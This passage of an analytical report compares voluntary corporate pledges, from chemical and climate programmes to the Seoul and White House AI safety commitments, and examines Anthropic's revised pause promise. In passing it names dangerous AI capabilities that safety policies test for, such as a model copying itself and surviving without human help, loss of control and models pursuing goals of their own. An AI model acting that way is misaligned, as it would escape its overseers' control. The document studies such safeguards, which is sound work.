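The chemical industry created Responsible Care in 1989, during a decade in which the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. The Bhopal accident in India, which killed thousands of people, had damaged every chemical company's reputation. The industry's trade association required all members to adopt ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes called for continual waste reduction without specifying an amount, and members assessed their own progress.

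King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), used the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database in which factories must report their emissions of listed chemicals. They covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business.

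The companies in Responsible Care were bigger and better known than non-members, and dirtier than similar firms. After 1990 they improved more slowly than non-members. Once the programme began, the yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and about 2 among members. When the researchers compared each firm only with itself over time, the difference in members' relative performance was no longer statistically significant, so they do not conclude that the programme did harm. They are more confident that it didn't help.

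Joining Responsible Care later made little difference. The firms that joined between 1991 and 1996 were also dirtier than their peers, and King and Lenox found no sign that they changed much afterwards. But companies had to join Responsible Care to belong to their trade association, so a firm could join mainly for the association's other services. Membership is therefore a weaker signal than a pledge that firms sign separately.

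King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the American nuclear industry's own safety body. The institute twice passed its private assessment of a plant to the government regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King argues that successful programmes depend on outside pressure and often use third parties to check compliance. By 2002, the chemical industry had replaced its old codes and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

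### Did the 33/50 programme cause the cuts?

The EPA's 33/50 programme had clearer targets. In 1991 the agency invited companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995. Participants could choose which of the chemicals to cut, as Resources' *A Voluntary Approach to Environmental Regulation* explains, and taking part did not change their legal duties.

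Madhu Khanna and Damon reported in 1999 that participants reduced their toxic emissions by more than other firms, though by less than the programme's goals. Vidovic and a different Khanna (2011) studied individual facilities from 1991 to 1995 and found little evidence that those in the programme emitted less than they would have otherwise.

Measuring from 1988 helps explain how a programme can look successful without causing much of the reduction. A factory that released 100 tons in 1988 and had already cut that to 75 by 1991 needed to cut only 8 more tons to reach the 33% target. It would have kept its promise, but made most of the cuts before anyone asked it to promise anything. OpenAI and Anthropic were in a similar position in Seoul, where they promised to publish safety frameworks they already had.

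However, comparing participants with outsiders can understate what a programme achieved. If fear of a law leads companies to cut emissions, those that never signed may cut theirs too. King and Lenox suggest that something like this happened with Responsible Care, which may have drawn attention to the firms outside it.

### Violations and ratings give opposite answers

In August 2019 the Business Roundtable, a group of chief executives of large American companies, published a statement that companies should serve employees, communities and the environment as well as shareholders. The chief executives of 181 companies signed it, and 59 more had signed by November 2022. The statement resembles the vaguest parts of the AI pledges because it states good intentions but sets no targets.

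Raghunandan and Rajgopal (2023), in *Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?*, compared 141 original signatories with 3,961 other listed companies, weighted so that as a group they resembled the signatories in size, profitability, growth and other financial traits. They looked up the penalties federal agencies imposed in 2018, the year before the statement, and in 2020, the year after.

In those years a signatory was 21.2 percentage points more likely than its peers to have broken a federal rule. The gap was 14.3 points for labour rules and 10.8 for environmental rules. Signatories did not improve relative to their peers after signing. They also spent about 4.4 times as much on lobbying.

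The 40 late signatories the researchers could study had about the same record as their peers. This is the reverse of the Climate Challenge, where the early group did better. The researchers reason that the first signatories must have had stronger reasons to join, since signing was riskier when nobody knew how investors would react. They may have wanted to distract regulators from a poor record, though the researchers couldn't test this. With only 40 late signatories to study, a real difference could also have gone unnoticed.

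Dammann and Lawrence (2024), in *CEOs' Endorsements of Stakeholder Values*, studied the same statement and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They argue that signing is a credible signal, because an executive who signs and then mistreats workers risks public shaming. They found that Refinitiv, which rates firms on social responsibility, gave signatories better scores for their treatment of employees, communities and the environment, and that signing predicted further improvement in some of those scores. Signatories were also slightly more likely to stop doing business in Russia after it invaded Ukraine in 2022.

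Most of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure. Raghunandan and Rajgopal also found that the signatories had higher Refinitiv scores, but they cite research showing that these scores mainly reflect how much a company discloses, and they found that the signatories' lead shrank after the statement. The exits from Russia are better support for Dammann and Lawrence's argument, since leaving a country costs money and takes more than disclosure. But the difference was slight and concerns one unusual event.

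### Climate targets that disappeared

Companies that set their own climate targets have made more precise promises than the Roundtable signatories, usually with a number and a date. Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, followed 1,041 firms whose targets ended in 2020. Of these, 88 (9%) missed their target and 320 (31%) had targets that disappeared, so at most 61% could have met theirs.

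Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) gives the example of Finnair, a Finnish airline. When 2020 arrived, the airline's financial statements didn't mention its 2020 target. The company had set two new ones, to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and to reach net zero by 2045.

Companies faced few consequences for missing a target. The media covered only three of the 88 failures, and Jiang and colleagues found no significant reaction from the stock market and no fall in the firms' environmental scores. *Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets*, an earlier version of the study, adds that media sentiment and environmental scores improved when firms first reported their targets. Companies thus gained from setting targets and faced almost no penalty for missing them, so careless firms should be happy to sign. Having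 a target also barely distinguishes a large company now, since 84% of S&P 500 companies disclosed one in 2025 (Tonello 2026, *Emission Impossible*).

This study doesn't compare early with late adopters, and it relies on what companies told CDP, an organisation that collects environmental disclosures. A firm could obscure a missed target by no longer reporting on it, and AI firms can do the same.

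### What carries over to AI

The Climate Challenge is the closest of these programmes to the White House commitments. Both had a prominent launch with senior politicians and no penalties, and in both the industry hoped to avoid or shape a law. In each programme, the first group to join was more visible than the second, had already done more of what the pledge described, and later did better. Based on the utilities' experience, we would therefore expect roughly the gap seen between the July and September 2023 signatories, even if the pledge itself had changed nothing.

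The methods used to study older programmes don't carry over to AI firms. A ton of carbon dioxide is the same at every power station, but there is no agreed unit for how safe an AI model is. The Climate Challenge study had 62 early joiners, while the White House commitments had seven. Researchers could look up what chemical firms emitted before Responsible Care existed, but nobody scored AI firms on safety before the commitments of July 2023. King and Lenox warned that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries, because few have such detailed public reporting.

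The existing scores for AI firms rely heavily on what the firms publish, so they resemble Refinitiv's ratings more than a federal record of violations. The Business Roundtable studies suggest this difference could matter a great deal.

Pollution is also a steady harm, so a year of emissions is good evidence of how well a company runs its plants. King and Lenox left accidents out of their measure because accidents are too rare to be informative about a particular firm. Most of the dangers the Seoul pledge was meant to prevent are also rare, so an AI firm could have a good record for years either because it was careful or because nothing had gone wrong yet.

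AI firms also face different commercial pressures. Utilities in the 1990s were heavily regulated, and many could pass approved costs on to their customers. An AI firm that delays a model may lose customers to a competitor, so the utilities' record may be too optimistic a guide to whether AI firms will keep expensive promises.

### A base rate for early and late signatories

Three of these programmes allow a rough comparison of early and late joiners with firms that stayed out:

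| Programme | Outcome | Early joiners | Late joiners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate Challenge | Carbon dioxide per unit of electricity | Lower emissions | No significant difference |
| Responsible Care | Toxic emissions | Dirtier, with slower or similar improvement | Dirtier, with no clear change after joining |
| Business Roundtable | Penalties for breaking federal rules | More violations | No significant difference |

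Early joiners did better in one of the three programmes. If nothing else is known about a firm that signed early, it has a roughly even chance of behaving better than a similar firm that didn't sign. The chance is probably somewhat higher, perhaps 60%, if the first signatories are under close scrutiny and had already begun the work, as the early utilities had. These figures are a judgement based on three very different programmes, and a fourth could easily change them.

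Early and late joiners alike met at most about six in ten of their climate targets, which specified a number and a date, even though the companies wrote those targets themselves.

Late joiners didn't do measurably better than outsiders in any of the three programmes, so a late signature should barely change an observer's estimate of a firm.

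## Whether the safety frameworks promised in Seoul were delivered

Researchers could check corporate climate targets because the targets came with a number and a date. AI firms have made few promises of that kind. The main one is the Seoul pledge of May 2024, in which each signatory agreed to publish a safety framework, with thresholds for the risks it would not accept, before the Paris summit opened on 10 February 2025. Anyone could see whether a firm had kept this promise by publishing a framework, whereas a firm may be guarding its model weights without saying how.

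### Who published a framework

The Midas Project (2025) graded the sixteen original signatories nine days after the deadline and found that ten had not fulfilled every part of the commitment. Six got an F, and Anthropic got the best grade, a B−. The grades reflect both whether a firm had published a framework and how good it was. Meta, for example, was among the ten even though it had published a framework that month.

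METR has kept a simpler count of published frameworks. Its first analysis, in August 2024, covered three, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The March 2025 update covered twelve (METR, 2025). By then there were twenty signatories, because four firms had joined just before the deadline. METR still counted twelve in December 2025, and no company that lacked a framework in March, shortly after the deadline, had published one in the following nine months.

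Twelve out of twenty is 60%, about the same as the share of climate targets that companies could have met. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* also names the firms that fell short, so it is possible to see whether the ones that had already signed at the White House did better:

| Earlier pledge | Published a framework | Published something less | Published nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House, July 2023 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | None | Inflection |
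| White House, September 2023 | Cohere, Nvidia | IBM | None |
| None | G42, Magic, Naver, xAI | Samsung | 01.ai, MiniMax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

Eight of the ten Seoul signatories that had also signed at the White House published a framework, compared with four of the ten that hadn't. If the earlier pledge were unrelated to delivery, a gap at least this large in the same direction would occur about one time in twelve. That is suggestive, but nationality predicts delivery slightly better. Nine of the eleven American firms published a framework, compared with three of the nine from elsewhere. The earlier pledge made no visible difference among the American firms, since seven of the nine that had signed it delivered, as did both that hadn't, xAI and Magic.

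Three of the eight already had frameworks before the Seoul summit. Anthropic and OpenAI had theirs in 2023, and Google DeepMind published its own a few days before the summit. Of the other seven White House signatories, five delivered frameworks.

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) counts eight of the twenty signatories as having failed to deliver, including all three Chinese ones (Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.ai). The eight also include IBM and Samsung, which did publish documents. METR describes IBM's as a summary of its existing AI governance and Samsung's as a safety framework for on-device AI, meaning AI that runs on products such as phones. The pledge was about severe risks from the most capable models, so eight is the right number on a literal reading, but the other six apparently published nothing at all.

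METR's count is the latest to cover all twenty firms. In June 2026 the Future of Life Institute rechecked some of them and found that Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) and Mistral still had no published framework, sixteen months after the deadline. It did not check the other four.

Some of the missing firms have a reasonable excuse. The commitments cover only frontier models, and Inflection hasn't been near the frontier since Microsoft hired most of its staff. Z.ai has a weaker excuse. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, concluded that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) when it came out that June. Z.ai can point out that the best American models were ahead, but two months later it warned that its next model was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws.

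Mistral may have a framework that the public can't see. It signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and Stelling and colleagues note that signatories must give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. Regulators could use such a framework, but Mistral promised in Seoul to publish one.

Z.ai's delay in producing a safety framework is odd because its leaders have been quite willing to sign public statements. Its chief executive, Peng Zhang, signed the October 2025 open letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it can be done safely and the public supports it. No leader of the other eight developers in the institute's index signed it. Z.ai also answered the institute's survey, which xAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral did not.

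### Why firms broke such an easy promise

On the signalling view, firms should keep a promise this easy to check, because q, the chance of being caught breaking it, is close to 1. A campaign group graded the results within days. So the firms that published nothing must have expected to lose very little. Mistral's customers mostly want a capable model they can run themselves, and I doubt many asked about the Seoul deadline.

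Keeping the promise also involves more than writing a document. Once a firm publishes a threshold, people can point out when a model crosses it, and in California a regulator can now fine a large developer for breaking its own framework. A firm that expects to be behind the frontier for years might prefer not to commit itself.

The timing of the twelve frameworks that were published is the clearest sign so far that an AI pledge made firms act. Nine frameworks were new to METR between August 2024 and March 2025, and several firms, including Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, published in the days just before the Paris summit. Companies that would have written frameworks anyway had no particular reason to finish them in the same fortnight. But the EU and California were soon to require frameworks from the largest developers, so the pledge may mainly have led firms to publish sooner.

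### What the frameworks contain

The Seoul text required thresholds and a pause commitment, as well as a document with the right title. METR's comparison of December 2025 shows which of the twelve frameworks had these parts:

| Part of the framework | How many have it | Missing from |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | 9 | Cohere, Naver, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Cohere, Magic, Nvidia |
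| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| All three | 6 | |

Only Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had all three. Ten months after the deadline, then, fewer than a third of the signatories had published the main things they promised. This measure is slightly harsh, because the Seoul text asks for risk thresholds, which a firm could define without mentioning capabilities. Five of the six had signed the White House commitments in July 2023. That is a better result for the early signatories than the simple count, though several of them have since weakened their conditions for halting.

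The thresholds vary widely in how specific they are. OpenAI treats a model as "High" risk in biology and chemistry if it can give people with basic relevant training meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI must then have strong safeguards in place before releasing the model. The threshold specifies who is helped, what they are helped to do, and the baseline for comparison, but not how much help counts as "meaningful".

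In its policy, Magic gives only illustrative capability levels and promises to develop detailed tests before it deploys frontier coding models. Cohere's framework covers malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outputs and insecure code. These are sensible concerns for a company that sells AI to businesses, but they are not the catastrophes that the governments in Seoul were worried about.

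Stelling and colleagues examined the same twelve frameworks in much more detail. They drew up 65 weighted criteria, based on how industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance manage risk, and scored each firm on each one. They gave a reason and suggested improvements for each of the 780 scores. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%.

They also worked out what a firm would score if it matched the best of the twelve on every criterion. Suppose there were two criteria of equal weight, and one firm scored 60% and 10% on them while another scored 20% and 50%. Each firm would average 35%, but a firm that copied the better score on each would get 55%. Across the real frameworks this figure is 54%, three times the median:

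| Area | Best of the twelve combined | Median firm |
|---|---|---|
| Governance: who decides, and who checks them | 75% | 20% |
| Treatment: safeguards and monitoring | 54% | 21% |
| Identification: finding the risks | 47% | 16% |
| Analysis: setting limits and measuring against them | 39% | 17% |

The 54% is more damaging to the firms than the 18% because the newness of the field doesn't explain why a firm leaves out something a competitor has already put in writing. A firm could defend a low score by arguing that nobody yet knows how to manage these risks, and Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

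The excuse that the science is unsettled is weakest for governance. Firms can name a senior executive responsible for risk without solving any scientific problem, and banks have done so for years. Only Anthropic described such a role in detail, and it scored 75%. G42, Cohere and Microsoft each scored 25% for mentioning something similar, and the median score was zero. Seven of the twelve firms also scored zero for involving internal auditors.

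The immaturity of the science is a better excuse for the lowest scores on analysis. No firm reached 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate. Most used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving a measurable condition. In its framework, Microsoft defends qualitative thresholds as flexible while the field is still learning, which is reasonable. But a statement of intolerable risk was the most direct request in the Seoul text, so the firms did worst on something close to the centre of their promise. Most also scored near zero on plans for discovering risks that nobody has listed yet.

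### Documents and conduct

Stelling and colleagues scored what companies wrote, which they acknowledge may not match what companies do. They also scored whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was, and the scoring involved judgement. Anthropic's score of 34% therefore doesn't mean that it takes a third of the precautions it should.

Z.ai had no published safety framework in June, but it later did roughly what a framework is supposed to make a company do. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks that August while it tested and strengthened the model's safety controls. The delay was short, but it put Z.ai at some disadvantage in a market where Chinese firms constantly release new models.

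A company can also do less than its framework promises. The Future of Life Institute reported in June 2026 that Anthropic and Meta had put most of the policies in their frameworks into practice, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI were still working on it. OpenAI had had a framework for two and a half years by then. Anthropic's entry is based on its own answer to a survey, and nobody outside these companies has checked them all in the same way. The finding is therefore better evidence about the three firms that admitted they hadn't finished than about the two that reportedly nearly had.

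Firms also change their frameworks after delivering them, and both xAI and Google DeepMind have loosened the wording of theirs. Stelling and colleagues point out that when a company publishes no log of its changes, outsiders can't easily tell whether it has learned something or is backing away from a promise.

Changes to Anthropic's framework are easier to track than those of most companies. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, four from September 2023 to May 2025 and five since February 2026, so anyone can compare them and see what was removed. But with such frequent revisions, a grade goes out of date quickly. Anthropic's 34% was for a version from before February 2026, when the company dropped its commitment to pause. The institute still gave Anthropic the best grade for frameworks in the summer of 2026, a B−, with OpenAI on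 C+, Google DeepMind on C and Meta on C−.

### Late and missing system cards

The other promise that outsiders can easily check is to report publicly on new models, usually in a system card. Firms made this promise at the White House and again in Seoul. Neither pledge set a deadline for the reports, and in 2025 people argued over whether three firms had kept the promise.

Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 without a model card. It called the release experimental and said it would publish a card when the model became generally available. It published a short card in mid-April, which critics complained contained little about dangerous capabilities. In late August, sixty British MPs and peers signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was keeping them and that Gemini 2.5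 had gone through safety checks, including some by outside testers.

I think Google kept to the letter of the pledge. Firms pledged in Seoul to assess a model before deploying it and to be open about how they do so, but not to publish a report on launch day. Still, calling the release "experimental" is a poor excuse for the delay when anyone could use the model. The pledge doesn't require much if a firm can postpone its report by choosing a label for the release.

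OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to developers on 14 April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson said it wouldn't get one because it wasn't a frontier model. About a month later, OpenAI published some of the model's safety test results online.

Whether OpenAI broke a promise by releasing GPT-4.1 without a safety report depends on the pledge. Its defense that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model holds under the Seoul commitments, because OpenAI already had stronger models. But the July 2023 White House commitments set the bar at the frontier of that time, which included GPT-4, and GPT-4.1 was better than GPT-4. Unless the frontier in that text was meant to move forward over time, OpenAI owed the public a report.

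xAI signed only in Seoul. The framework it published in February 2025 was a draft that applied to unspecified future models, and the company said it would produce a revised version within three months. It missed that deadline in May and published the final version in August. In between, on 9 July, it released Grok 4 without a system card, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised it in public. Dan Hendrycks, who advised xAI on safety, said that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. xAI published no results until it released a model card in August, about six weeks after the launch.

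xAI's record is the worst of the three, since it missed a deadline that it had set for itself and then released its best model with no report at all. That fits the idea that the July 2023 signatories behave somewhat better. Google and OpenAI weren't exactly models of promptness, though, and OpenAI never published a card for GPT-4.1. All three firms count as having delivered a framework, so a firm's place on METR's list didn't predict whether it would publish a report in time for users to read it.

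The cards can also leave out a lot. Stanford CRFM found in 2025 that Amazon, Google, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI earned no points for disclosing facts about the model itself, such as its size and architecture. Those facts matter less for safety than test results do.

### Firms that never signed

If signing in Seoul had made much difference, signatories should have better frameworks than similar firms that didn't sign. The Future of Life Institute's grades for frameworks allow a small comparison. Among the Chinese firms, Z.ai signed and Alibaba didn't, and both got a D−. Mistral signed and got an F, the same as DeepSeek, which didn't sign. xAI signed and published a weak framework, and its D was only one step above the grade of Alibaba, which had published none. In these comparisons, firms that signed without publishing a framework got no better grades than the firms that hadn't signed.

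The Chinese firms that stayed out of Seoul still made safety pledges. Zhang and colleagues describe a domestic set of AI safety commitments that seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed in December 2024. The companies promised to assess models for safety before release and to keep testing them afterwards. DeepSeek reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking ability but didn't publish the evaluations.

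Chinese AI companies rarely publish safety test results for their models. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Only 31 had a published safety result that could be matched to the specific model, and only nine of those had one by launch. Two of the nine companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, signed the Seoul pledge. The overall figure combines all nine companies, so it doesn't show whether those two did better than the rest.

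The 3.6% figure probably makes the companies look worse than they are. The review goes back to 2021, before anyone had made a pledge, and firms may have tested models privately. Many of the 857 were presumably far from the frontier and outside the scope of the Seoul pledge. The publication of only nine results by launch is harder to excuse, because nine companies released many serious models in those years.

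Then on 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a policy on systemic risk, as Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) reported the next day. It covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. A fuller account in Chinese, by 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, explains how it works. DeepSeek sorts its unreleased models into three tiers in each risk area:

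- L1 models are less capable in that area than the strongest open-weight model. DeepSeek can release them after ordinary safety assessments.
- L2 models match or beat the strongest open-weight model but not the best models that firms offer only through controlled services. They need extra analysis, safeguards and approval.
- L3 models match or beat those frontier models. DeepSeek will release the weights only if its tests show a sufficient margin between the remaining risk and its red line.

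A committee of at least seven people from management, safety, legal and other teams must approve the release of weights for any L2 or L3 model. Before releasing a model's weights, DeepSeek also tests the model without the safeguards that run on its own servers, because those safeguards don't come with the download. This rule is sensible, and stricter than testing the protected version that users see on a website.

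The tiers measure risk against competitors, a weakness that Stelling and colleagues had already found in several signatories' frameworks. If the strongest open-weight model scores 50 on a test of hacking ability and DeepSeek's scores 49, DeepSeek's model is in L1. If the scores a year later are 80 and 79, DeepSeek's model is still in L1, although it may now be able to do serious damage. DeepSeek could correctly argue that its own release adds little risk because criminals would otherwise download the model that scores 80, but if every firm reasons this way, the standard falls for all of them.

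Even so, DeepSeek's policy does much of what the Seoul text asked for, although the company didn't sign it. The pledge is unlikely to be the reason. DeepSeek's four risk areas closely match the four that Zhang and colleagues list from the EU's code of practice, so the company may have drawn on European rules, or on what its competitors had already written to satisfy them. DeepSeek had a published framework two and a half years after the May 2024 pledge, whereas Zhipu, which signed, still had none after two years.

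## Whether costly promises held: pausing, computing power and outside testing

Promises to pause work on a model are a better test of early pledges than promises to publish a safety framework. Publishing takes some staff time, but pausing could make an AI firm lose its place among the leading developers. A careful firm should accept some disadvantage to keep its promise, up to a limit, while a firm that never meant it should drop it once it starts to fall behind.

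OpenAI also offered a fifth of its computing power for safety research, and several firms agreed to let governments test their models before release. But the promise to pause has the longest written record, especially at Anthropic, which keeps its old policies online.

### The pause Anthropic promised in 2023

Anthropic (2023) built its first Responsible Scaling Policy around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Its models were then at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic promised to have stricter security ready before it trained such a model and stricter safeguards ready before it released one, and to pause if these measures weren't ready.

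Anthropic designed its tests to give warning before a model became dangerous. It measured progress in effective compute, roughly the computing power a model would have needed if training methods had never improved. It planned to test after every fourfold increase and to set the warning threshold at about a sixth of the dangerous level. If a model would become dangerous at 12 units, for example, the threshold would be 2 units. If a model passed at 1.9 units, Anthropic would test again by 7.6 units, which is above the threshold but below 12.

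Anthropic promised to stop training and investigate if a test suggested that a model was close to the next level and the safeguards weren't ready. If it decided that the test had been too cautious, it could write a better one, amend the policy and resume training. If the model was close to the next level, training would stay stopped until the safeguards existed. If the model had already passed that level, staff would lock down its weights and senior executives would consider deleting them. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

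Anthropic left itself few ways out of its promise to pause. In an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards a global catastrophe, it could loosen the rules after consulting governments. In a footnote, it rejected the excuse that other firms' models were just as dangerous. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, the company called the pause perhaps the most notable part of its policy and stressed that it was acting unilaterally.

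In October 2024, Anthropic added a wider exception in a footnote to the second version of its policy. According to GovAI, it allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor had passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. The summary of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) still described "a public commitment not to train or deploy" catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) repeated the sentence. Someone who read only the summary would have thought the promise was unconditional.

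Anthropic's public log of changes (2026) also includes the problems it admitted in 2024 from its first year under the policy. It had finished one round of tests three days late, which hardly matters. More seriously, its tests in one area weren't designed to guarantee the sixfold margin, and it had no technique that could predict the margin confidently. Its plan for never overshooting a danger level depended on that margin.

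### The promise to define the next level

Anthropic promised in 2023 to define ASL-4 before it trained an ASL-3 model, so that it would never reach one level without rules for the next. It wrote in its announcement of the policy that this included defining the ASL-4 safety measures. In May 2025 it turned on ASL-3 safeguards for its new model, Claude Opus 4, and critics, including the journalist Garrison Lovely, accused it of quietly dropping the promise.

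Anthropic has a partial defence. It rewrote the policy in October 2024, so the 2023 wording was no longer in force. In March 2025 it also set out more dangerous capabilities that would call for protection beyond ASL-3, such as substantial help for a state weapons programme with moderate resources, but it didn't specify that protection. When it explained version 3.0 in February 2026, Anthropic (2026) conceded that its higher levels were still "largely undefined" and said it had left them so on purpose, hoping to fill them in later. That explanation is more favourable to the company than the 2023 policy, which set a deadline for defining them.

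Anthropic also made the ASL-3 security standard easier to meet in the month it began to apply. Until then, the only insiders Anthropic did not have to guard against were highly sophisticated ones working for a state. From 14 May 2025 the standard excluded all sophisticated insiders, so Anthropic no longer had to be able to stop a skilled employee from stealing a model's weights. Anthropic recorded the change publicly and called it minor. Cheap-talk theory would predict that a firm weakens a commitment just before it takes effect. However, Anthropic put substantial effort into the rest of ASL-3, including classifiers, which are programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for help with weapons.

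### What changed in version 3.0

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Most of the costly promises moved into the recommendations.

| | September 2023 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers action | Tests for the next safety level, at fixed intervals | Anthropic's judgement that a model has crossed a broadly described threshold |
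| What Anthropic then does | Stops training until the safeguards are ready | Carries out its company plans and explains its decision in a Risk Report |
| Competitors' behaviour | Irrelevant except in an extreme emergency | Determines whether Anthropic must delay |
| Safeguards for future levels | Anthropic defines them in advance | No fixed list, only a recommendation that developers make a strong argument for safety |
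| Money for a pause | Anthropic plans its finances to allow one | No equivalent promise |
| Outside checks | Anthropic publishes test results where possible | Outsiders review Risk Reports in some cases, and check procedures about once a year |

Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model. In practice, "highly capable" means the model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year.

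- **Anthropic is ahead.** If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- **Every competitor is careful.** If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, it will delay until it is at least as safe as they are.

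If a competitor merely adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily delay.

These conditions leave out the case that people worry about most, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Suppose Anthropic has five close competitors, and each has an 80% chance of being able to make a strong safety argument. If the chances are independent, there is only about a 33% chance that all five can (0.8 to the fifth power). Anthropic would also need strong evidence about each of them, even though firms keep their best models secret. A model that was dangerous only because it could help make biological weapons wouldn't meet the definition of "highly capable", so neither promise would cover it. Anthropic promises to keep its ASL-3 protections for that danger.

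In April 2026 the company clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate. Every AI firm has that freedom, including those that never promised anything.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's main argument is that if one developer paused while others continued with weak safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the firm that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the industry. Anthropic acknowledged that this hadn't happened yet, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

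It also found that the thresholds were less clear than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't prove that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models had arrived by the time the work was finished. A pause based on such evidence might not persuade anyone else to stop. Some of the safeguards may also be impossible for any single company to achieve. The research organisation RAND judged that nobody can currently protect model weights against the most capable state hackers.

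GovAI reports that Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gave another reason. If crossing a threshold means an expensive pause, a company has a motive to decide that it hasn't crossed it. Removing the threat of a pause should make the company more honest about the danger.

The argument against pausing alone is coherent, but Anthropic could equally have made it in 2023, when it had competitors and promised to pause anyway. Since then, Anthropic has learned that governments were slower to act than it had hoped. The argument also depends on how long a pause would last. A firm six months ahead of its competitors could pause for three months and still be in front, whereas a year's pause might leave it with little influence. Anthropic's promise to delay when it has a clear lead reflects this, but a firm level with its competitors might also be able to pause for a few weeks without losing much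 influence.

### The critics, and a view in between

GovAI researchers Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Releasing one in breach of a pause commitment would have drawn public scrutiny and perhaps the attention of regulators. Publishing a Risk Report that admits to high risk and defends the release anyway won't cause the same outcry. A pause would also have been a credible warning to everyone else.

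They add that many people took the old commitment to be binding and that Anthropic didn't correct them. The company's defenders can point to the footnote, whose escape clause made the promise conditional from the start. But Anthropic could have put the condition in the first paragraph if it had wanted readers to see the promise as conditional.

Williams and Freund nevertheless came round to a more favourable view. They think Anthropic had three choices. It could keep the promise and pause, falling behind. It could keep the promise but use the escape clause, which would tempt it to understate how much risk it was adding. Or it could openly drop the promise, explain why and offer something else, which they think was the best choice. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, so they felt the public had lost less than it seemed.

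It is better for a firm to revise a promise openly than to break it silently, because outsiders can lower their expectations before they rely on the promise. But if a firm can revise any promise, even openly, before it becomes hard to keep, its promises offer little protection. So it also matters whether the firm kept the old promise while it applied, and when it made the change.

Anthropic does fairly well on its conduct under the old policy, since it switched on the ASL-3 safeguards without proof that its model had crossed the threshold for them. The timing of the rewrite looks worse, because Anthropic was about to reach one of the old thresholds. On 10 February 2026, it announced that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, meaning the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, but admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and more subjective.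 Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed that threshold and kept only a much higher one. Crossing the old threshold would not by itself have forced a pause. It would have required Anthropic to explain how it had reduced the risk of models pursuing goals of their own, and the company was already writing reports on that subject.

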